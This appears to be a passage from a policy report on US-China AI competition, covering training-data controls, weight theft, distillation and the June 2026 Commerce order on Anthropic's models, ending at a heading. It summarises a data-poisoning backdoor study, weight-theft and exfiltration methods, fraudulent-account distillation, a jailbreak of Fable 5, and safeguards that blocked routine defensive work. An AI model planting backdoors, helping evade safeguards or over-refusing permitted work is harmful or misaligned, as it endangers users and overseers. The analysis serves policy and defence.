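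Researchers have a stronger complaint, which is that the program exempts work done under federal grants and some clinical research but has no general exemption for research that other sponsors pay for. If a private foundation paid an American university to employ a geneticist living in Shanghai, the university could not legally give her access to 150 American patients' genomes. In April 2025, the National Institutes of Health separately barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access databases, which hold genetic data that cancer researchers use. Because the ban is by country, it shuts out a hospital in Beijing as completely as a military laboratory.

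### The training data that Chinese developers can still get

The Data Security Program does little to slow a Chinese developer training a general-purpose model. It excludes data that is widely available to the public, which makes up most of what these models learn from in the first stage of training. Common Crawl, an American nonprofit, gives away copies of billions of web pages. If the US government shut it down, Alibaba could scrape the web itself. But health and genetic records are scarce and useful for medical models, so restricting them may delay some Chinese medical research.

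The program also excludes data that does not relate to individuals, even if it is a trade secret, so it does not restrict some of the most valuable training data that American companies make.

Developers have already scraped most of the useful web, so they now pay for material written by experts. They also buy "reinforcement learning environments", simulated workplaces where a model practices tasks and is scored. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint with a grading guide written by consultants and designers. For programming, a vendor might supply a company's old code with the bugs still in it and check whether the model finds the fixes the company's engineers made.

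ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that sell such data to Chinese laboratories. It reports that AfterQuery gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China, while Mercor, one of the largest vendors, gets about 2 percent. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers.

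The usual estimate of the trade is $500 million a year. It may be unreliable, since the newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces it to two data-labeling entrepreneurs who relied on market estimates from Tencent and ByteDance executives. For comparison, Hovde (2025) estimated in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that each leading AI laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on labeled data.

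These purchases can save Chinese developers computing power as well as labor. A new environment often has bugs, such as a grading guide that rewards the wrong behavior, which a developer may find only after long practice runs. Those runs depend heavily on fast memory, which China lacks partly because of American export controls. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese laboratories buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work. American laboratories can pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights, but a vendor can still use what it learned to make a similar product for someone else.

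*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the government could stop these sales under existing law. The argument has a reasonable basis, because a simulated PowerPoint is software and the EAR cover unpublished American software, though most of it needs no license. BIS could send Mercor or AfterQuery an "is informed" letter requiring one. Z.ai, a reported customer for such environments, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so selling it covered software would already require a license.

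A rule for the whole industry would be harder to write. It would have to distinguish a training environment for finding software vulnerabilities from one for making slides, even though the same code can teach a model both to fix a bug and to exploit it. Chinese companies could also hire the experts directly. Still, selling this data to Chinese laboratories requires a contract and a payment, so BIS has a much better chance of controlling these sales than the copying of public web pages.

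### Poisoning a model's training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change how a model behaves. An attacker may use it to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when someone enters a particular phrase. Ordinary testing can miss the backdoor because the tester doesn't know the phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, perhaps 0.1 percent, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They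 repeated each setup three times and also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes, which made 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured success by how unpredictable the models' output became after the trigger.

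Poisoning the training data with 100 documents did not work, but 250 documents worked on every size of model. The attack was almost as effective on the largest model as on the smallest, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016 percent. If an attacker had to poison 0.1 percent of the data, as previously assumed, the attack would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

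The researchers also tested a more dangerous behavior at a later stage of training. They fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Anyone can put 250 documents on the web, but to sabotage a frontier model, an attacker would also have to get them past the developer's filtering and deduplication. The study tested backdoors that make models produce gibberish, in models much smaller than today's best, and did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive later safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Nobody has shown that a similar number of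 documents could make a model write subtly insecure code for the Pentagon.

Tampering could be easier through companies that label data, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than web collections and developers often buy them from contractors. Hovde warns that relying on foreign labeling companies could introduce vulnerabilities into American models, and wants BIS to monitor the industry. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes the 2026 breach at Mercor, which supplies leading American laboratories. A hacker who can copy such a vendor's files might also be able to alter them. Mercor is based in San Francisco, so a ban on foreign suppliers would not have prevented the breach.

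### Voluntary advice on data security

In May 2025 the National Security Agency and other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published guidance on securing AI data. They advised developers to record where their data came from, limit who can change it, encrypt it and check it for signs of tampering.

The guidance recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. If a library publishes a dataset's hash and an attacker later changes one word, a developer who recalculates the hash will get a different code. This check detects changes made after publication but does not show whether the original file was clean. If someone edits Wikipedia just before a dataset's makers copy it, the poisoned page will still have a valid hash.

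This guidance is voluntary for private developers. It does not require them to record their data sources, let outsiders inspect their data or tell the government when they find poisoned data. The government has more influence over its own suppliers. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI contractors, covering data poisoning among other risks.

Mandatory rules would be useful but difficult to enforce. An inspector could check that OpenAI keeps hashes of its files and controls access to them, but nobody can read hundreds of billions of words to find 250 poisoned documents. Requiring developers to report poisoning attempts would be cheaper. An attacker may plant the same documents where several companies will collect them, so a warning from one company could help the others remove them.

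### Federal scientific data and the Genesis Mission

The government can also increase the supply of good data. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a program that uses AI to speed up research. Its central project is a computing platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific datasets, so that developers can train scientific models and use them to plan experiments.

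The order gave the department 120 days to choose its first datasets and models and plan how to add more from universities, companies and other agencies. The department had 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. By December 2025 it had signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

Preparing the data may take longer than signing agreements. The laboratories have decades of measurements and simulations, but a file from a 1990s experiment is of little use if nobody recorded the units or the instrument's settings. Officials also have to keep nuclear weapons data and other secrets out of shared collections. Industry cannot easily do this work, because the government owns many of the records and the people who understand them work in its laboratories.

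The Protein Data Bank shows how valuable such a collection can be. Scientists spent decades determining the shapes of proteins and depositing them in this public archive, which American agencies help fund and Chinese researchers can download. DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, used the data to train AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence.

The Department of Energy therefore has to decide whether to publish each dataset or restrict access to it. Publishing lets more scientists find errors and new uses, but helps Chinese developers as much as American ones. Restricting access to vetted users preserves a US advantage, but excludes many of the American university researchers the program is supposed to help. Secrecy makes the most sense for weapons data and for the laboratories' unpublished results with a clear military use.

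### Copyright

Copyright law affects how cheaply American developers can use books, articles and other writing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States’s Greatest Hurdle*, published in Lawfare, calls copyright lawsuits an "existential threat" to American AI laboratories. It says that training datasets for frontier language models double in size about every seven months, and that China's government is working to supply its developers with data.

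The early rulings suggest a smaller threat. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought and scanned, but did not allow it to keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, or about $3,000 each for roughly 500,000 titles. At $20 each, used copies of them all would have cost about $10 million. The settlement was expensive because of how Anthropic got the books, and other developers can avoid that mistake.

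Other rulings are less reassuring for developers. Two days after the Anthropic decision, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not proved that its models hurt their sales. He added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many cases. Earlier that year, a judge in Delaware had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which used a competitor's legal summaries to build a search tool. The Supreme Court has not settled whether training on copyrighted work without permission is legal.

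If the courts required a license for every work, large developers, which already spend about $1 billion a year on labeled data, could probably buy most of what they needed from publishers. A startup or university could have more trouble, since it would need to negotiate with thousands of owners and might not find some of them. The rule could therefore strengthen the largest American companies and make it harder to start new ones.

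Chinese developers would have an advantage if they could ignore the copyright restrictions that American developers face. In a 2024 paper, DeepSeek described using about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. American authors can sue Anthropic in San Francisco, but would struggle to collect damages from DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Congress could remove this advantage by making all training legal, at the authors' expense. It could also set a standard license fee, as it has for some uses of music, so that developers could use every book without negotiating for each one.

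## Theft of model weights and copying through model outputs

A Chinese developer that cannot get enough chips or data to build a frontier model can try to copy an American one. It can steal the weights, which gives it the model itself, or train its own model on the American model's answers (distillation), which gives it a rough copy. Either way, it skips much of the computation that chip controls are meant to restrict.

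### What a thief still needs

A company with stolen weights could skip the training run. According to the research organization RAND (2024), besides the weights it would need only enough computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which it might work out from the weights.

The computing power needed to run a model depends on the number of users. Two H100 servers can run a copy of DeepSeek's V3, which would be enough for a small team of hackers. Serving the public takes far more. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported using about 1,800 H800 chips on average to run V3 and its reasoning model R1 for all its users. The best American models are probably larger and would need more chips.

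Chip controls would still matter after a theft of model weights. They could keep a Chinese company from offering the stolen model to millions of customers, though they would do little to stop an intelligence agency from using it. The stolen copy would also fall behind as American laboratories released new models, so the thief would have to steal again or have enough chips to improve it.

### RAND's five security levels

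RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the kind of attacker each should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, prompt software updates |
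| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
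| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

SL4 covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, and SL5 covers the handful that the same state cares about most. If Beijing made stealing a particular model a national priority, the laboratory would need SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

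The experts agreed closely on the first two levels but not on the highest ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operations. RAND warns that many state attacks never become public, so the known cases understate the danger.

### What the laboratories say they meet

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had activated its own "ASL-3" security standard for Claude Opus 4. The standard is roughly comparable to SL3. It is meant to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not state hackers or sophisticated insiders who already have access to systems that handle the weights. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet possible.

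Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale directly. It recommended SL2 for models that could significantly help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These levels were targets, and Google did not claim to meet SL4. OpenAI sets its own security requirements without RAND's levels, so outsiders cannot easily compare them with those of the other two companies.

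Outsiders also can do little to check these claims. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers. A laboratory that did so with a frontier model would not meet even SL2.

### Why the highest levels take years

At SL4, a laboratory can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so it may have to change how it sets up its data centers. It also needs staff with experience fighting intelligence agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of requirements for frontier laboratories, sets a target of 2028 or 2029 for SL5. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan for them years in advance.

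The measures also slow research. An engineer at SL3 may need a colleague's approval before accessing the weights. At SL5, an engineer could not connect a laptop to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. Some of RAND's experts wanted to let only a few dozen people use the weights, but others considered that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

The experts also argued about limiting how fast data can leave the servers, perhaps because a limit low enough to slow a thief would also restrict how many people could use the model. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out only 1 megabyte a second, a thief who took over the whole connection would need 23 days to copy them, which gives the laboratory time to notice. But 1 megabyte a second carries enough text for only about 5,000 people, if each receives 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token. A million such users would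 need 200 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could copy the weights in under three hours.

The laboratory could divide its users among many sites, each with its own limits, but every site would then hold another copy of the weights to protect.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. The Justice Department says the device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television, Asianet Newsable reports. According to the criminal complaint, OpenAI used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. No court has ruled on the allegations.

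Jay Clayton, who heads the president's AI task force, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States. He said companies must guard against commercial and state-sponsored espionage, but he did not call this case state-sponsored.

Knowledge of training methods is harder to lock up than model weights because researchers have to discuss it with one another. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that such knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A recorder in a conference room could capture a description of a new training method, though not a weight file of several terabytes, and that description might save a competitor months of experiments.

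### ECCN 4E091

BIS has written one export control specifically for model weights. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and appeared on BIS's control list under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091.

The control covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed a license to send these weights to any country, and that BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. A license exception let companies headquartered in allied and partner countries receive them. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment.

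Openly published weights were exempt from the license requirement, no matter how capable the model was. Meta could have posted a model online for anyone in China to download, while OpenAI would have needed a license to send a comparable closed model to an Indian cloud company. The exemption is less odd as a security measure than it looks, because requiring a license for one more copy achieves nothing once weights are public. BIS could have restricted publication, but that would have caused a major dispute over free speech and open research.

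The control never had any practical effect, because the Trump administration declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026.

Enforcing the license requirement for model weights would mainly have limited where companies could lawfully put copies of their best models, and so the number of places to steal them from. It would not have stopped hackers, because they would not have sought a license. FedScoop reported that BIS was also supposed to enforce security conditions for storing the most advanced models. Now that the requirement is gone, Microsoft can put a frontier model on its chips in Malaysia without a license for the weights, unless BIS has sent a letter restricting that model.

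### The controls that remain

BIS still restricts the chips that a thief would use to run a stolen model, and the November rule limits how many of those chips Chinese companies can rent. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the part of the Diffusion Rule that extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to destinations worldwide. BIS can also use "is informed" letters to restrict named models, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

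Criminal law covers the theft itself. Under the Economic Espionage Act, a person who steals trade secrets to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer under that act for copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers. Such a case can deter other employees, but it cannot recover the files. American prosecutors can also rarely arrest a hacker in China.

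Neither the export rules nor criminal law requires a laboratory to meet a particular security level. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it lets them choose the protections.

A new BIS license requirement for model weights would raise a First Amendment question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech anyway. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, whose export the government then controlled. But unlike source code, which people write and can read, a list of billions of weights is unreadable. The speech argument is probably strongest for a developer that wants to publish its weights and weakest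 for a company secretly sending them to a foreign customer.

### Training on another model's answers

The answers a developer collects for distillation are especially useful if they show how the original model works through a problem or uses tools such as a web browser. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

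In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models. It said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to get around its access restrictions, and it described software for collecting answers automatically. OpenAI did not give a count like the one Anthropic published later that month.

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China.

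| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the developer allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

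Training a model on this many answers takes very little computing power. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so one pass through the data would take about 3.6 × 10^21 operations (6 × 37 billion × 16 billion). A company renting the most computing power the November rule allows, about 758 H100s, would finish in a little over three hours. If the exchanges were ten times as long, training would take about a day and a half.

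But the developer has to start with a capable model of its own. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 900 times as many as in this example. Copied answers also do little to improve the model on questions the developer did not ask. Distillation can therefore save a Chinese company much of the expensive trial and error in the later stages of training, while chip controls still slow the earlier stages.

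### How strong the accusations are

Anthropic and OpenAI are interested parties, because they compete with the companies they accused, whose models are often cheaper, and Anthropic has campaigned for stricter chip controls. Anthropic said it identified the three developers from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, but it has not published the evidence in enough detail for outsiders to check.

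The figures also do not measure how much the copying helped. DeepSeek allegedly accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, too few to explain most of its progress. MiniMax allegedly accounts for about 80 percent, so Anthropic's case against it is more serious. Some of the exchanges could have been ordinary testing or product use, but those do not normally involve thousands of fraudulent accounts.

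None of the three companies immediately answered reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek had responded to similar claims in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. Its researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3, on which R1 was based, contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, but said they had not deliberately added any in the final stage of V3's initial training.

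Critics in the United States called Anthropic hypocritical because it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its own use of pirated books. That weakens Anthropic's claim to special protection but doesn't make the company's accusation false. Copyright may not help the American companies, because the US Copyright Office does not register machine-written text without enough human authorship. A company can sue over a breach of its terms of service, but collecting damages from a Chinese developer would be difficult.

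### The response in Washington

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. He promised in his memorandum that the government would share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defenses and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. He also conceded that the copies did not match the originals' full performance. The Chinese government rejected the accusation.

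The memorandum prohibited nothing, but its promise to share information could be useful. When a developer closes a suspicious account, the customer may move to a competitor, and competitors can be wary of exchanging customer information because of antitrust law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing some information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

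The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Bill Huizenga. It would have the government identify foreign groups that extract important technical features from closed American models and punish them, possibly with sanctions. The threat might deter MiniMax or Moonshot, which want foreign customers and investors. Its effect on DeepSeek would depend on whether the president was willing to carry it out, and Commerce has already held off putting DeepSeek on the Entity List during the trade truce.

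### Why account checks only slow copying

A laboratory cannot tell from a single question whether the user will train a model on the answer. It has to look for patterns across many accounts, such as large numbers of similar requests. This is difficult because, by Anthropic's figures, the alleged campaigns averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses Claude every day could reach in a few weeks. A usage limit low enough to stop such an account would also stop the programmer.

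Identity checks make each fraudulent account more expensive and slower to replace. They are less effective against people who use a real customer's account or buy access through a reseller. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some business customers to provide government identification before they can use certain advanced models. After the campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and startups, the account types it said fraudsters used most.

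Much of the burden of these checks falls on honest users, who wait longer for access, hand over private documents and may lose their accounts by mistake. Checks can also be too slow to meet a sudden legal requirement. When Commerce demanded a license for foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic could not verify nationalities in real time, so it shut off the models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

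Laboratories can also make their models' outputs less useful for training other models. OpenAI shows users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text. This withholds some of the best training material from copiers, but paying customers also lose a way to find out where an answer went wrong.

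## Government limits on who may use frontier models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. National Law Review (2026) calls this the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. Commerce lifted the ban on June 30, and the government has since tried to influence the release of new models mainly by asking developers to cooperate. No American statute clearly lets the government decide who may use a frontier model.

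### The order of June 12

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defending important software.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, an "is informed" letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use either model, anywhere in the world. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says Commerce gave the company 90 minutes. The shutdown seems to have taken longer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening, and it got its first error at 9:59 p.m.

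Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it was disabling both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### Why a rule about nationality became a worldwide shutdown

Commerce restricted foreign nationals inside the United States as well as users abroad, treating their access as a deemed export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' status in real time, because an internet address in Chicago does not show whether the user is a citizen, a green card holder or a student from India. If Commerce had restricted only users abroad, Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses within hours. Some people would have got around the block, but Americans would have kept their access.

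Business accounts made it harder for Anthropic to tell which users were foreign nationals. Suppose a US hospital had built Fable 5 into its doctors' note-writing software. Every request would reach Anthropic through the hospital's account, whether the doctor was an American or a Filipino on a work visa. Even if Anthropic had checked the passport of the person who opened the account, it would not have known who was typing. National Law Review warned companies that they might also have to control software agents that send requests to a restricted model automatically.

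The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Alan Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### Two accounts of the risk

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also sells its own AI models.

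David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side, saying that the bypass made a working cyber weapon available and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave a somewhat different reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. A better safeguard would address Sacks's complaint but would not give the government that time.

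Anthropic said the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, which its safeguards had blocked out of caution. When it tested the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the demonstration code, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If these results are right, any help the order denied foreign hackers was still available from a Chinese company.

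Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. Its first statement also mentioned only the discovery of minor, known vulnerabilities, not the demonstration code. But the government has published no evidence for its account. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done this evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

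On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this particular bypass, but the government's broader worry is harder to dismiss. Anthropic says that with fewer safeguards, the same model can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than "all but the most skilled human security experts". Only the safeguards keep the public from using those abilities, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior.

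### Was using the model an export?

Lawyers first had to guess which law the Commerce Department had used for the Anthropic directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) suggested the department's powers over exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. But the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited two other provisions.

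BIS relied on two powers. A section of the EAR lets it require a license when an item might go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. A section of the Export Control Reform Act covers interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the firm finds no precedent for using these powers to require a license for every foreign person, whatever the country or use, as BIS did.

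The larger problem is whether using a model counts as receiving an export at all. The deemed export rule applies only if a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives neither. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and its older advice on rented computing power supports the same conclusion.

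Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can learn much of what a model does by collecting its answers, so access amounts to a slow release. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software, where a computer turns programmers' source code into object code that a person can hardly read. With enough work, an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

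Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be technology. Anthropic would then need a license to give that answer to a foreigner. This theory supports a ban on certain answers. To justify a ban on all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones, which the two sides dispute.

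BIS would have the strongest legal basis for controlling the weights, which are clearly technology. But the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so controlling them would not have restricted customers' access or addressed the bypass.

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to strike down the order. Its argument that Commerce exceeded its powers is one of the few that the Export Control Reform Act leaves open, and it is stronger here than in most export cases. But Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably removed most of the company's reason to sue, so the court may never decide the question.

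### How the models came back

A second letter from Lutnick on June 26 let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* quotes the wording). Anthropic said the organizations were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. The company was still seeking approval for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, when the controls ended on June 30. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1.

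The standoff lasted 19 days for the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts it at two weeks, and the investor Tomasz Tunguz puts it at three.

The more dangerous version of the model therefore came back first, which makes sense because the government could check a short list of organizations but not the public. Its early return also supports the complaint by CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the order hurt the people who defend computer systems. For two weeks, power companies and banks could not use the model to look for security flaws in their own software.

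To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks requests from programmers who are only fixing bugs more often than before. Fable 5 passes the requests it cannot answer to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also made four commitments. It will give the government earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas important to national security, along with their safeguards. It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other developers on a common voluntary standard.

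The company is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker more than existing tools could, worked for many kinds of attack, took little skill to use and was easy to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion. If officials and developers had agreed on such a scale in May, they could have argued in June about specific criteria rather than about whether the bypass was "minor".

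### Testing and staged release

The order to Anthropic came ten days after Trump signed a gentler executive order, which directed agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement with developers. Under it, a developer could give the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Officials and the developer would then choose "trusted partners" for early access.

CAISI can test a model's capabilities, such as its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and try to break its safeguards before public release. This is the most precise of the government's options, since a developer can repair a specific weakness without cutting off anyone's access. But testing can miss weaknesses. Anthropic says that American and British government testers, outside organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet the Amazon technique came to light within three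 days of the launch. CAISI also cannot stop a release.

In a staged release, the developer first gives a model to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day access to Mythos 5 was partly restored. OpenAI said it had shown the government the model's capabilities, limited the first release at the government's request and shared the list of partners with officials. It called the limited release a "short-term step" toward broader availability.

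Staged release avoids the main fault of the June 12 letter, because a developer can check a hundred organizations far more easily than the nationality of millions of people. It is also quick and needs no new law, because the developer agrees to it. However, it disadvantages customers outside the group. A small security company left off the list has no right to a hearing or an explanation, and its larger competitor may get the best model weeks earlier.

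It is debatable how voluntary staged releases are. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that refuses a request for a staged release therefore has to consider that Commerce might cut off its foreign customers the same day. The legal basis for doing so is weak, but a company can lose a lot of business before a court rules against the government.

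Kessler also confirmed that the June 12 letter went out without interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. War on the Rocks argues, in discussing the Amazon report, that one company's unverified warning can take another company's product off the market when no institution can check such claims.

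The threat of a cutoff also harms the government's own interests. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quotes Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who expects AI users to conclude that Washington could also cut off models from OpenAI and Google. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the order an effective advertisement for foreign governments to develop their own AI. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, sees a precedent in strict American controls on night vision equipment, satellites and encryption, which encouraged buyers to look elsewhere. But he thinks weak controls fail as well and does not expect any technical fix to last, so his advice is to "run faster".

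### The Pentagon and Anthropic

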